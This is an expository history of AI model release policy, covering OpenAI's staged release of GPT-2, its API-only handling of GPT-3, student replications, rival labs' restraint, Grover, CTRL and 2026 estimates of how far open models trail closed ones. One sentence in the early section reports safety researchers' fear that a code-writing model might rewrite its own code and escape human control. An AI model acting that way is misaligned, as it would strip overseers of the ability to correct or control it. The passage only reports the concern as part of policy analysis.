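The journalist Karen Hao describes the decision in more detail in *Empire of AI* (2025), a critical history of OpenAI. According to the chapter-by-chapter summary of the book on Pedro Doria's wiki, Altman wrote a memo in late 2019 saying that OpenAI had to be first in technical results, computing power, money and "preparation", which covered safety and security. He regarded products as the way to pay for research and stay ahead. OpenAI set up a division called Applied, under Mira Murati, to build the API and work out how to make money from it.

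Applied then clashed with the company's safety researchers. Applied's leaders argued that letting selected outsiders use GPT-3 was the safest way to learn how it behaved in the real world, and the quickest way to earn money. The safety researchers thought it was dangerous to give outsiders access before much more testing. They were particularly alarmed that GPT-3 could write code. According to SuperSummary's study guide to *Empire of AI*, they feared such a model might eventually rewrite its own code and escape human control. In the wiki's summary, the deadlock ended when rumours spread that Google was about to release something similar. Google in fact kept its own model, LaMDA, private for longer.

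Some of the objectors left at the end of 2020 to found Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main rivals. Hao (2025) writes in a later chapter, *Gods and Demons*, that their leader, Dario Amodei, was disturbed by what he saw as Altman's lack of transparency about the Microsoft deal. Many safety-minded employees came to feel that the company had commercialized work they had begun for safety reasons. Hao is unsympathetic to both camps and presents the split as a struggle for control as much as a disagreement over safety.

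OpenAI had to decide whether to offer GPT-3 to the public in 2020 and in what form. Money and fear of Google seem to have settled the first question, over the objections of safety researchers who thought it was too soon to let outsiders use the model at all. Nobody in these accounts proposed publishing the weights, which would have worried the safety researchers far more and left Applied with much less to sell. Both camps therefore had reason to prefer an API to publishing the weights, so the choice is little evidence of whose reason counted for more.

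After Meta published most of its OPT models in 2022, the safety case for withholding at least the smaller GPT-3 models was about as weak as the case for withholding GPT-2 had been in November 2019. OpenAI still did not publish them, and its commercial reasons for withholding them were as strong as ever.

OpenAI released CLIP's weights in stages over much the same period, which makes CLIP a useful comparison. OpenAI had safety worries about CLIP too, but no paid service to protect, and it eventually published every version. The comparison is imperfect because sorting pictures and writing text are open to different abuses, and CLIP was small enough for people to run themselves. However, people could also have run the smaller versions of GPT-3, and OpenAI kept those private. By the time it published gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI had stronger models to sell, which fits the commercial explanation well,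 although it had also tested gpt-oss for danger.

Safety may well have been a sincere reason for keeping GPT-3's weights private in 2020, when nothing like it was freely available. Revenue better explains why they stayed private as similar models became freely available.

Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's turn to profit came to trial in 2026, giving a court the chance to examine the company's motives. Musk, a co-founder and early donor, testified that Altman had assured him that OpenAI was committed to being open source and a charity, Courthouse News reported. OpenAI's lawyer told the jury that there was no record of anyone promising Musk to "open-source everything", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In closing, Musk's side argued that Microsoft's $13 billion had let OpenAI's leaders enrich themselves while they failed to open-source their technology or put safety first, according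 to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*.

The trial did not settle the matter because the jury found that Musk had sued too late, as OPB reported in *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

According to the Philadelphia Inquirer, OpenAI realised in 2017, two years before GPT-2, that it needed more money. The wiki's summary of Hao's book reports that the founders had privately acknowledged very early on, before 2017, that they might have to retreat from openness. OpenAI was therefore already short of money when it gave GPT-2's weights away. By 2020 it had gained a model people would pay to use and an investor that expected products.

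The two motives are also hard to separate because a company that watches how people use its model learns about both abuse and what customers want. *Hello, ChatGPT*, a chapter of the book *Supremacy*, traces OpenAI's later approach to advice that Altman had been giving start-ups for years, which was to get a product to users quickly and learn from what they do. In 2022 OpenAI offered its image generator DALL-E 2 to a waiting list of about a million people, in case it produced offensive or harmful pictures, and opened it to everyone five months later. OpenAI described this kind of release, which a start-up would call a product launch, as a safety practice called "iterative deployment".

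### Other companies copied the API

Other developers imitated the API much more readily than they had imitated the release of GPT-2. Cohere, in Canada, and AI21 Labs, in Israel, each trained a model similar to GPT-3 and charged for access to it, under rules very like OpenAI's. AI21 seems to have followed OpenAI's documents closely, because its terms of use contained several links to OpenAI's charter under AI21's own name.

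Robin said that OpenAI had published its rules partly to influence how others thought about governing language models, so this was roughly what it wanted. But companies that copied the API adopted its rules along with a way to make money, whereas copying the GPT-2 release would have meant spending months on monitoring and then giving the model away. Cohere and AI21 sold access to their models, so publishing the weights in stages would have given customers what they were paying for.

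The rules still depended on no equally good model being available to download. Robin worried about what would happen once one was, because people whom OpenAI had turned away could then run an open model with no rules.

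## How quickly outsiders copied the model

Outsiders had already copied GPT-2, as Robin feared they would copy GPT-3. In August 2019 two students published a model nearly as good as the full GPT-2, which OpenAI was still withholding. An undergraduate in Germany had announced a similar plan eleven weeks earlier but then changed his mind. Many researchers concluded that staged release was futile because anyone who wanted the missing model could build one. If they were right, other developers had a reason not to use it.

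### Why holding back looked futile

OpenAI had published GPT-2's design, along with code that could run the model but not train it. It withheld most of the training text but explained that it had collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to and other users had voted for. Anyone could collect similar pages. Outsiders still needed training code and a lot of computing power. An assistant professor at New York University told the press that one person with enough computing power could reproduce the results in a month or two.

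If any group that can copy a model publishes its copy, everyone has it. Suppose five groups can copy it, and each independently has a one-in-five chance of publishing within six months. The chance that none publishes is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. With ten groups, it is about 11%. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a related problem the unilateralist's curse. When several people can each act alone, the one who most underestimates the harm is the most likely to act, even if most of them judge it correctly.

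Far more than ten groups were doing AI research. In 2020 one leading conference accepted over a thousand papers from nearly 500 organisations, and more than half of the papers came from universities alone. University departments, unlike companies, have little power to order their researchers not to publish something.

Critics also thought the delay hurt researchers who wanted to build detectors more than well-funded propagandists, who could train a copy in secret. Vanya Cohen, one of the two students who published a copy, argued in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that withholding the model slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. Models like GPT-2 were the best available tools for detecting text written by such models.

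OpenAI, however, had only ever hoped to limit who could initially publish an equivalent. The low-skilled abusers it was watching for could use a full-size model only after somebody else had made a good copy available to download, no matter how early it had been trained.

### An undergraduate's deadline

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced on 6 June 2019 that he had trained a copy of the full GPT-2. This was 112 days after OpenAI announced the model. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019), Leahy wrote that he would publish the weights on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to.

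Leahy had taught himself machine learning in his spare time and had never worked with a transformer, the kind of neural network behind GPT-2. He worked on the project for about 200 hours, mostly in April and May, and spent €600 to €800 of his own money. Google lent him the processors for free. He later told the doctoral researcher who interviewed OpenAI's staff that the code OpenAI had published was "basically 80% of what you need". He thought most people who had studied AI to undergraduate level could have done the same with the same hardware. By June he had already published a smaller model, which was still slightly larger than the biggest version of GPT-2 OpenAI had released by then.

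He had admired OpenAI before but assumed that it was now hoarding information out of greed. The secrecy also attracted him. He considered himself a hacker and said it was "much cooler to do something scary". He suspected that OpenAI's announcement that GPT-2 might be dangerous had discouraged established researchers from copying it, because they had reputations to protect.

Leahy emailed OpenAI when he published his plan. The next day he spoke for about an hour with Jack Clark, who ran its policy team, and two of GPT-2's creators. Clark described possible misuse in more detail than OpenAI had in public, and talked about Russian disinformation during the annexation of Crimea. Leahy came away taking the danger more seriously but still inclined to publish the model. Many, perhaps most, of the strangers who wrote to him were in favour of publishing it.

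Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, changed Leahy's mind. He told Leahy that publishing this particular model would probably do little harm, but that it mattered that OpenAI had tried to set norms of caution before anyone built something truly dangerous. Leahy agreed at once and did not want to become famous as the first person to break such a norm. On 13 June, in *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, he announced that he would not publish the model. He wrote that researchers should be able to delay a release without facing ridicule, even if their worries turned out to be wrong.

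By then he also knew that his copy was poor. OpenAI had helped him measure it properly, and he reported the results the same day in *Addendum*. The scores are perplexities, which measure how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of one in twenty would have a perplexity of 20.

| Test | Full GPT-2 | Leahy's copy |
|---|---|---|
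| WikiText-2 (encyclopedia articles) | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA (last words of passages) | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| Penn Treebank (mostly news) | 36.51 | 202.29 |

Leahy doubted his model wrote even as well as the smallest GPT-2. He had used at least as much hardware as OpenAI but had to guess many of OpenAI's settings. He had also replaced OpenAI's training algorithm with one that needed less memory, because the original would not fit on his processors. Rowan Zellers, who led the work on Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, thought Leahy had got nearly everything right but trained on too little text. Leahy believed he had found the faults and could easily fix them, but he chose to stop.

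Commenters on the forum LessWrong pointed out that withholding a bad model is purely symbolic. Leahy mostly agreed, but he thought that someone might save computing time by starting from his weights, and that publishing them would undermine what he was now saying about norms.

Leahy's attempt to copy GPT-2 failed, so it is weak evidence that the model was easy to copy. It is better evidence about persuasion. OpenAI and its sympathisers won over Leahy, a student who disagreed with them about the danger, but only because he had announced his plan and asked for objections. Shlegeris later confirmed that he would not have talked to Leahy if Leahy had raised the matter privately.

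### OpenGPT-2

On 20 August, OpenAI took the absence of a full-size public copy as a sign that coordination between developers was "difficult, but possible".

Two days later Cohen and Aaron Gokaslan published a copy of GPT-2. They had studied together for master's degrees in computer science at Brown University and had no previous experience with language models. *OpenGPT-2*, the announcement they wrote with colleagues, said that OpenAI's strategy relied on GPT-2 being hard to copy without specialist knowledge, and that they had shown it was not.

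They altered the training code that the Grover team had put online in May so that it would train a model the way OpenAI had trained GPT-2, leaving most of the settings unchanged. To collect the text, they took Reddit links that had more than three votes and extracted the writing from each page. Then they removed Wikipedia, which several standard tests draw on, along with pages in other languages, near-duplicates and very short documents. They had to guess how OpenAI had cleaned its text, because OpenAI had not published the details and did not answer their emails.

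Gokaslan and colleagues' model predicted text slightly worse than the full GPT-2 on most tests but better than the 774-million-parameter version. It was the first model of roughly GPT-2's full ability that anyone could download. They justified publishing it by arguing that many others could do the same, and that such models were the best defence against machine-written text. Unlike Leahy, they did not tell OpenAI's policy team beforehand. They had emailed some of the GPT-2 paper's authors to ask for technical help.

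The Brown graduate students also published the text they had collected, as a dataset called OpenWebText, so later groups that wanted to train something like GPT-2 didn't have to collect their own. According to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023), the dataset found a new audience when chatbots became popular.

People disagreed about how expensive all this was, partly because they were pricing different things.

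| What it covers | Cost |
|---|---|
| One full-size training run at cloud prices | $25,000 to $50,000 |
| Computing that Google lent to Leahy, by his estimate | About $43,000 |
| Computing that Google lent for OpenGPT-2 | About $500,000 |
| A slow, frugal run, by Gokaslan's estimate | Under $10,000 |

Gokaslan and Cohen's post originally gave a cost of $500,000. That paid for ten models, each trained a little differently, at about $50,000 a model, and the first turned out to be the best. After a reader objected that most people did not have a spare half a million dollars, they removed the larger figure as misleading and kept an estimate of $50,000. Gokaslan said that someone who already had working code and was willing to wait more than a month could train a model for under $10,000. He thought the barrier to copying GPT-2 was too low for staged release to suit it.

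Gokaslan's estimate applies to someone who knows from the start which settings will work. He and Cohen did not, so they trained nine more models to see whether they could do better. Leahy did not know either, and got a bad model from his $43,000. A realistic budget for a beginner in the summer of 2019 was probably well above the cost of one successful run, though a company or a government could still have easily afforded it.

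### Why Google paid

None of the three students could have afforded the computing they used. All of it came from the TensorFlow Research Cloud, a programme through which Google gave researchers free use of its own TPU processors.

Google was generous with computing power. Leahy got his first access without saying what he wanted it for, but his processors had too little memory for the full model, and he more or less gave up. Google's team then wrote to ask how he was finding the hardware and whether he was working on any papers or posts. He mentioned GPT-2 and said that he would need a pod, a large cluster of TPUs, and the team offered him one. Gokaslan and Cohen first applied through the programme's website and got nowhere, then found someone at Brown who knew the head of the programme.

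Leahy thought somebody at Google found the whole thing funny. Gokaslan's more convincing explanation was that Google wanted to promote its own processors, called TPUs. Most developers used Nvidia's graphics processors, but for a while in 2019, TPUs were by far the easiest hardware for training a model like GPT-2. Google wanted researchers to publish papers showing this. Developers have to adapt a large model's code to the type of processor it will run on, so companies that built on the researchers' work would have to rent TPUs. Gokaslan called GPT-2 "really good marketing" for TPUs. Nvidia had the same incentive, and in August it published Megatron, code for training even larger models on its own processors.

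After the fuss about Leahy, the Google team asked Gokaslan and Cohen to release their model quietly because it feared headlines about Google handing out dangerous computing power. Gokaslan and colleagues stated that Google's help did not mean that Google endorsed their views.

OpenAI had thought mainly about other research groups that might replicate the model, and had tried to talk to them. The companies that sold computing power had as much influence as those groups over how long OpenAI's head start lasted, and they gained from shortening it. Gokaslan said that even without Google's help, he could have trained the model with unused Google credits from a start-up where he had a friend.

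### How much of the release came too late

OpenGPT-2 appeared 189 days after OpenAI announced GPT-2. The staged release took 264 days, so for the last 75 days, more than a quarter of the release, people could already download a near equivalent of the model OpenAI was withholding.

For the other 189 days, the delay largely did what OpenAI had wanted. Nobody could download a model like the full GPT-2, and OpenAI published three of its four versions in that time. OpenGPT-2 also made less difference than it would have in the spring, because only the last and smallest step of the release remained. OpenAI had released its own 774-million-parameter model two days earlier, and readers in the Cornell study found that model's writing nearly as credible as the full model's.

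Replication also influenced the schedule before anyone had published a full-size copy. OpenAI had already taken replication into account in May, and Cameron admitted that the spread of similar models contributed to the decision to publish the full one in November. OpenAI was therefore releasing models both as it became satisfied that they were safe and as withholding them became pointless.

Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review at the time that staging had not been particularly useful for GPT-2, because the work was so easy to replicate, but that it might set a precedent for later projects. If easy replication was the only obstacle, staged release should have appealed most to a developer whose model was much harder to copy, and OpenAI had such a model within a year.

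### GPT-3 took four times as long

Training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, 124 times as many as the 2.5 × 10²¹ used for GPT-2. At GPT-2's cost per operation, one run would have cost between $3 million and $6 million, far more than a student could get just by asking.

Leahy tried to copy GPT-3 anyway, this time with EleutherAI. He was still concerned about dangerous AI, but he now thought that researchers needed to study GPT-3 closely because later models could be much riskier. He said that with GPT-2 you could "plug the parts together", but GPT-3 had to be split across many machines, which he could not have managed alone. He found this "surprisingly tractable" for about ten people, who could adapt code that Microsoft and Nvidia had published.

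Hardware was the harder problem. Google supported EleutherAI too, but could not spare enough TPUs for long enough, and by December 2020 the group was ready to give up on a full-size model. Then CoreWeave, a former cryptocurrency-mining company moving into cloud computing, offered a deal. EleutherAI would test CoreWeave's Nvidia processors and work out what customers needed to train large models, and in return it could train its own model on them and give it away. A worldwide chip shortage delayed the plan. In April 2021 Leahy said CoreWeave had ordered hundreds of processors, but they were not arriving.

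Clark, who had left OpenAI by then, wrote in his newsletter in March 2021 that Google published principles for responsible AI while helping others to release models that raised ethical problems, and so avoided responsibility for releasing them. A member of EleutherAI replied that the head of Google's programme knew exactly what the group was doing.

OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper in May 2020. The main open models that followed it were these:

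| Model | Developer | Published | Parameters | Who could download it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | EleutherAI | June 2021 | 6 billion | Anyone |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI | February 2022 | 20 billion | Anyone |
| OPT-175B | Meta | May 2022 | 175 billion | Approved researchers |
| BLOOM | BigScience | July 2022 | 176 billion | Anyone who accepted the licence |

In February 2022, twenty months after the GPT-3 paper, EleutherAI's largest model was still only about a ninth of GPT-3's size. If BLOOM counts as the first equivalent that anyone could download, the replication lag was just over two years, about four times as long as for GPT-2. The true lag may have been longer, since models of the same size can differ a good deal in ability. OpenAI had also improved GPT-3 and by early 2022 was offering customers a version trained to follow instructions, so a copy of the 2020 model no longer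 matched what they could get from the API.

By early 2022, DeepMind, Huawei, a South Korean company, and Microsoft together with Nvidia had all trained language models on the scale of GPT-3, but they kept them private. EleutherAI was willing to publish one but lacked the hardware. The lag was long because training was so expensive that only a few organisations could do it, and most of them did not want to give such a model away.

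OpenAI's own caution probably helped a little to discourage copying. Cameron said that OpenAI finished GPT-3 some months before it released the paper, and that it deliberately wrote "a really big, dull paper" with few examples of what the model could do. This would have made GPT-3 less exciting to a student looking for something scary to copy.

### A longer head start, and no staging

Fast replication does not explain why OpenAI published no weights for GPT-3, because OpenAI had a longer head start than it had with GPT-2. The nine-month staged release of GPT-2 slightly outlasted that head start. On the same schedule, OpenAI would still have been more than a year ahead of any open equivalent when it published the largest version of GPT-3. It could even have spread the release over two years, which is closer to the time Solaiman thought research on a model's social effects might need.

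OpenAI could not have known in 2020 that it had a two-year head start. Cameron called the head start "tiny" and put it at "a year, at best". But the whole GPT-2 release took less than a year, so even a one-year head start would have left time for another staged release of that length.

OpenAI began a staged release of CLIP in January 2021, well after two students had overtaken its first staged release with OpenGPT-2. This also suggests that OpenAI had not decided staging was futile. When the doctoral researcher asked why OpenAI had staged CLIP's release, Robin said that the reasons were "basically the same" as for GPT-2: OpenAI was unsure how people might misuse the model. Robin added that OpenAI had learned things from releasing CLIP this way, including that people would use it to steer image generators.

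A good reply is that a long head start also makes an API more valuable. A company can charge for its model and enforce its rules until someone publishes an equally capable one, which took about two years for GPT-3 and six months for GPT-2. Robin thought that a developer who spends millions on training a model and then uploads the weights gives up its only chance to influence how people use it. On this view, the cost of training mattered most, because it made staged release workable for the first time but also made an API the better option for OpenAI.

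This reply is convincing, but it means that fast copying can't be the reason OpenAI gave up staging, because copying had become slow. Slow copying instead helps explain why the API worked, both as a business and as a way to prevent misuse. Staged release would then appeal only to a developer with a long head start and nothing to sell, which fits OpenAI's position with CLIP fairly well but few other cases.

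Robin expected the head start to grow. If a training run one day cost billions of dollars, no cloud company would give one away, and a few companies and governments would be far ahead. Training runs have since become much more expensive, but the head start has not grown as Robin expected.

### How far open models trail in 2026

Computing gets cheaper, so any particular model becomes easier to copy as it ages. *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (Willison, 2024) describes code by Andrej Karpathy that could train a model like the smallest GPT-2 for about $20. Karpathy estimated that one of the small GPT-3 models, which OpenAI never published, would cost about $2,000 to train. For a developer at the frontier, though, the important question is how soon somebody publishes an equal to its newest model. Several groups now estimate this regularly by checking how long ago closed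 models first reached the level of the best open-weight model.

In 2024, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, estimated that open models were 5 to 22 months behind closed models, depending on the task (cited in *Beyond the Binary*, a 2026 paper on open-weight policy). It later combined many tests into a single index, on which open models were three months behind. In May 2026, it reported that the lag had averaged four months since January. The difference in score was about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (2026), described the gap as slightly wider than in October 2025.

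A separate calculation from June 2026 gives a similar answer. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had matched OpenAI's GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5, was well ahead of both, with 60 points on the index against 51, so this lag does not mean that open models will catch up with it in another 3.4 months.

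Open models are further behind in some of the abilities that would worry a developer. The British government's AI safety institute put the gap in cyber capabilities at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). In October, Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the leading open model. In September, it had found a gap of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of flat-pack furniture.

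People who use the models for demanding work tend to give larger estimates of the gap. *Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community* (2026) cites a rule of thumb that open models trail closed ones by six months to a year, and reports that open models are less useful for theoretical physics in practice. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, expects open models to keep chasing closed ones, but warns that a single number hides which abilities it covers. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) finds no visible tendency for closed models to pull away.

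Most of these estimates fall between three and seven months, so a leading closed developer's head start in 2026 looks much closer to GPT-2's six months than to GPT-3's two years. A single training run now costs far more than three students could borrow from Google, but companies that can afford one are publishing the results. A closed developer that spent nine months releasing its best model in stages would probably find, as OpenAI did, that someone else had published an equally good model before it finished.

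These figures measure how far open models trail closed ones, so they don't give the right head start for a developer that already publishes its weights, such as Z.ai. Such a developer would need to know how soon another open model would match its own.

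## Other developers did not wait

OpenAI's head start in 2019 depended on rival developers as well as on students trying to copy GPT-2. Several companies and university groups were training their own large language models that year, and each decided for itself when to publish the weights.

A developer that delays a release bears the losses alone, because others can win users, citations and press coverage by publishing first. The public is safer only if everyone with a comparable model waits, since an abuser needs only one. So a developer that would gladly wait along with everyone else has little reason to wait alone, and doing so may even backfire. The Partnership on AI's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* gives the example of an organisation that delays its system to work on preventing harm, while a competitor uses the time to launch a similar system without doing that work.

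If this were the whole story, rivals would have published large models in 2019 as soon as they had them. Most did not.

### Six companies that held back

Hugging Face was then a chatbot start-up and now runs the main website for downloading open models. It trained its own version of GPT-2 soon after OpenAI's announcement and said in May 2019 that it would not publish a bigger model until OpenAI did. One of its employees told the doctoral researcher who interviewed OpenAI's staff that going first would have been unfair, since Hugging Face had borrowed so much from GPT-2. The company also assumed that OpenAI would publish soon.

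In August 2019, AI21 Labs, which later sold access to a model like GPT-3, announced a text generator called HAIM but published only a version with 345 million parameters. OpenAI recorded this in its timeline of the year. AI21 disagreed with OpenAI. It thought people were exaggerating the fake-news risk and doubted that anyone could suppress the technology. But it said it was following OpenAI's lead "for now", out of respect for colleagues who had thought hard about the problem.

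The other four companies gave less explanation. The table lists the main models that groups other than OpenAI announced between May 2019 and February 2020, apart from direct copies of GPT-2.

| Model | Developer | Announced | Largest version | Weights anyone could download |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grover | University of Washington and Allen Institute for AI | May 2019 | 1.5 billion | Smaller versions, then all from September |
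| Unnamed research model | Facebook and Harvard | June 2019 | 1.4 billion | None |
| HAIM | AI21 | August 2019 | Not published | 345 million |
| Megatron | Nvidia | August 2019 | 8.3 billion | 345 million |
| CTRL | Salesforce | September 2019 | 1.6 billion | All |
| T5 | Google | October 2019 | 11 billion | All |
| Meena | Google | January 2020 | 2.6 billion | None |
| Turing-NLG | Microsoft | February 2020 | 17 billion | None |

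Facebook's researchers had built their model to study how to detect machine-written text. The company also withheld Pluribus, a program that beat professional poker players, because people could have used it to cheat online. Google trained Meena, a chatbot, on social media conversations. Adiwardana and Luong (2020) wrote in *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything* that Google was weighing the risks and benefits of publishing the weights and might do so in the coming months. It does not seem to have published them.

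When Microsoft announced *Turing-NLG*, it offered a private demonstration to a small group of academics. Cameron, the senior OpenAI employee, attributed this to worry about the risks of text generation. But The Register (2020) reported that Microsoft also spoke of "new opportunities for Microsoft and our customers", and noted that the model could summarise documents in Office or help people write emails. These plans gave Microsoft a commercial reason to withhold the weights, whether or not it thought them dangerous.

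Nvidia and Microsoft also released their code much more freely than their weights. Nvidia's *MegatronLM* describes how the company split an 8.3-billion-parameter model, 5.6 times the size of GPT-2, across 512 graphics processors, and points readers to the code. In September, *Megatron-LM* (Shoeybi, 2019) announced that Nvidia was releasing the weights of a smaller model too. The model in Nvidia's *Megatron LM 345M* is about as big as the version of GPT-2 that OpenAI had published in May. According to VentureBeat's *Microsoft trains world's largest Transformer language model*, Microsoft gave away DeepSpeed, its code for training very large models, on the day it announced Turing-NLG.

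One of the Brown University students who had copied GPT-2 said a high-school student with enough money could train such a model using Nvidia's code. Withholding the weights therefore kept the model from people without money, who were the abusers OpenAI had been watching on forums. It did much less to stop a well-funded group, and the published code later helped EleutherAI try to reproduce GPT-3.

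### Why companies went along with it

Cameron said Nvidia kept its largest model private to avoid bad publicity. Cameron thought OpenAI had "changed the press dynamics" by talking loudly and for a long time about the dangers of AI. Ten years earlier a company could present any new system as good news, but by 2019 it had to expect questions about misuse.

This evidence is second-hand, because Cameron was describing other companies' motives, and the account credited OpenAI with influencing them. The doctoral researcher could not get interviews with the people who had built these models. But the explanation fits AI21, which held back while saying that the risk was exaggerated, and it fits the request from Google's cloud team that the Brown students publish their copy quietly. Nvidia also had little to gain from releasing a finished model, because it makes its money from processors.

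Companies were also better able to follow a norm than universities were. The big industrial laboratories review their researchers' papers before publication, and managers can block a paper or use the same authority to keep a model's weights private. In 2020, for example, Google's reviewers asked Timnit Gebru, who worked on AI ethics there, to hold off publishing a paper about the risks of large language models. Google said the paper did not meet its academic standards. Many outsiders suspected that the company wanted to suppress criticism, and Gebru left over the dispute.

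Companies also employ lawyers, press officers, policy staff and others to worry about such things. Cameron was in touch with Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI. A doctoral student at a European university pointed out to the researcher that a lab paying someone $200,000 a year can tell them to follow a norm, which is much harder in academia.

A norm that rests on fear of headlines is fragile, though, because a company that is mainly afraid of being the first to publish loses that reason to withhold its model once someone else has published. A company that believes its model is dangerous has a reason to withhold it for as long as the danger lasts.

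### Grover changes its release plan

The group that came closest to copying OpenAI's method in 2019 was a University of Washington team that thought OpenAI was wrong. Rowan Zellers, a doctoral student, led the team's work on Grover, a model that writes fake news articles. They began in April and published in late May. Users could give Grover a headline, author, date and news site to base an article on, which made it easier to direct than GPT-2. People rated its propaganda as more trustworthy than propaganda written by humans.

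Zellers's team built Grover to study the threat and defend against it. A model that generates text has learned which words it tends to choose, so with some further training it can recognise its own writing. Zellers reported in *Why We Released Grover*, published in The Gradient, that Grover could distinguish its own articles from human ones with 92% to 97% accuracy, and that it flagged 96% of GPT-2's news articles as fake without training on any. The accuracy depended on assumptions about how the attacker generated the text. OpenAI estimated in August that a detector in real use would need to be right at least 99.9% of the time.

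The team published its code, the detectors and the smaller generators immediately, but held back the largest generator, Grover-Mega. Researchers could apply for it by email, and more than 30 teams got it. Zellers checked applicants by looking up their names on Google. Before starting on Grover, his group had asked OpenAI for access to GPT-2 and was disappointed when OpenAI offered only a restricted demonstration of one of the smaller versions.

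Zellers did not think Grover-Mega was dangerous. Training it had cost about $35,000, which a serious propagandist could easily afford, and its articles were not good enough to do much damage. He told the doctoral researcher that he held it back because publishing it at once might "rub people the wrong way". Some of his colleagues in language research did consider such models dangerous. He also disliked making up the rules alone, since another group could release a larger model the next day under different rules. He suggested that a paper's reviewers might vote on whether the weights should be published.

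Zellers, Holtzman, Rashkin and colleagues made Grover-Mega public on 17 September 2019, seven weeks before OpenAI published the full GPT-2. They explained in their code repository, *Grover* (2019), that several months had passed and other groups had released large language models, so there was "little harm in fully releasing Grover-Mega". The Partnership on AI uses the term "evented release" for when a developer waits for an outside event, such as a rival being about to publish. Grover's release began in stages like GPT-2's, but its last step depended on what other developers had done rather than on how people had used the smaller versions.

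### Two companies publish everything

Salesforce, a business software company, released CTRL in the same month and called it the largest language model yet made public. It was slightly bigger than the full GPT-2 and far easier to steer. Many researchers had dismissed the fears about GPT-2, arguing that a propagandist could not control what it wrote. CTRL's users could choose from more than 50 control codes, each standing for a kind of text in the training data. The model continued the words "A knife" as a satisfied customer's review of kitchen knives when given the code for reviews, and as a scene with a scream and a spider when given the code for horror. Another code was for the style of Reddit's conspiracy forum.

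A user could even make up a web address. When the researchers gave CTRL an invented CNN address about a president meeting a British prime minister, the model wrote about George W. Bush if the address contained the year 2007, Barack Obama for 2014 and Donald Trump for 2018.

*CTRL* (Keskar, McCann, Varshney and colleagues, 2019) describes how Salesforce considered misuse before publishing, through an exercise in imagining malicious uses and a review by experts from the Partnership on AI. It gives two main reasons for releasing everything: openness and replication are central to science, and history suggests that scientists' voluntary moratoriums do not adequately govern technologies with many uses. Salesforce's *Introducing a Conditional Transformer Language Model for Controllable Generation* adds that researchers defending against misuse need access to the tools, as they do in computer security.

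The argument about moratoriums is weaker than it looks, because voluntary restraint may do some good even when it is inadequate, and it tends to fail partly because someone decides not to take part. Salesforce also adopted the monitoring used in staged release, but it had no larger version left to withhold if it learned of something alarming. It asked users to email the team about what they were doing with CTRL, and attached a code of conduct that Keskar and colleagues admitted had no legal force.

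Google published T5 with less discussion. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates the code repository to 17 October 2019 and lists the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use and alter the material, including for profit. In *Exploring Transfer Learning with T5*, Roberts and Raffel (2020) offered the trained models as well as the code and did not discuss misuse. The largest version had 11 billion parameters, seven times as many as GPT-2.

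T5 was less of a threat to OpenAI's plan than its size suggests. Google had trained it to fill in missing words and intended it for tasks such as translation, summarising and answering questions. It could write at length, but only after further training. When Roberts and Raffel asked a fine-tuned version to fill a long gap in a sentence about peanut butter sandwiches, it produced a rambling recipe page that included childhood memories.

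The T5 post appeared four weeks after Google announced that it was withholding Meena, a chatbot less than a quarter of T5's size. Google seems to have judged the two models by their intended use. The public would talk to a chatbot and might provoke it into saying something offensive, whereas T5 looked like a research tool. That distinction is understandable for a company worried about its reputation, but someone who wants to misuse a model can ignore its intended use once they have the weights.

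The six companies held back in 2019 without any formal agreement. For six months no rival published a model equal to the full GPT-2, which is hard to reconcile with the view that developers always race to publish. However, the companies gave up little by waiting, since they expected OpenAI to finish its release within months and none of them was making money by giving weights away. Their restraint also did not stop two students and Salesforce from releasing models.

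### What the Partnership on AI tried

The obvious remedy was for developers to agree on rules. In March 2019 the Partnership on AI, whose members include companies, universities and campaign groups, held a dinner with OpenAI to discuss this. Guests acted as the review board of an imaginary technology company and decided whether to publish a breakthrough, such as software that made realistic video or found security flaws. Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley report in *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?* that the guests soon had to consider rivals, because refusing to publish might delay the technology by only a few months or years if other laboratories were making similar progress.

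A survey of 20 researchers found no agreement on what the norm for publication should be. One group favoured openness in almost every case, another thought a review before publication might be useful, and a third preferred sharing within trusted groups. They did agree that if the field restricted publication, everyone should follow the same rules.

OpenAI began working with the Partnership on such rules in June. The early results did not support staged release. Solaiman and colleagues list Salesforce's decision to publish CTRL as one of the first trials of a process built on this work. After a review inspired partly by GPT-2, Salesforce released CTRL, a slightly larger model, in full while OpenAI was still withholding the largest version of GPT-2.

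Developers also lacked an easy way to talk to each other. OpenAI complained in August that it was unclear whom to contact at other organisations about unreleased models, and that such conversations meant being candid about proprietary systems. Neither the Grover team nor Salesforce told OpenAI's policy staff before publishing. Solaiman and colleagues urged laboratories to try better ways of communicating, since the effect of one laboratory's decision to publish often depends on what others decide.

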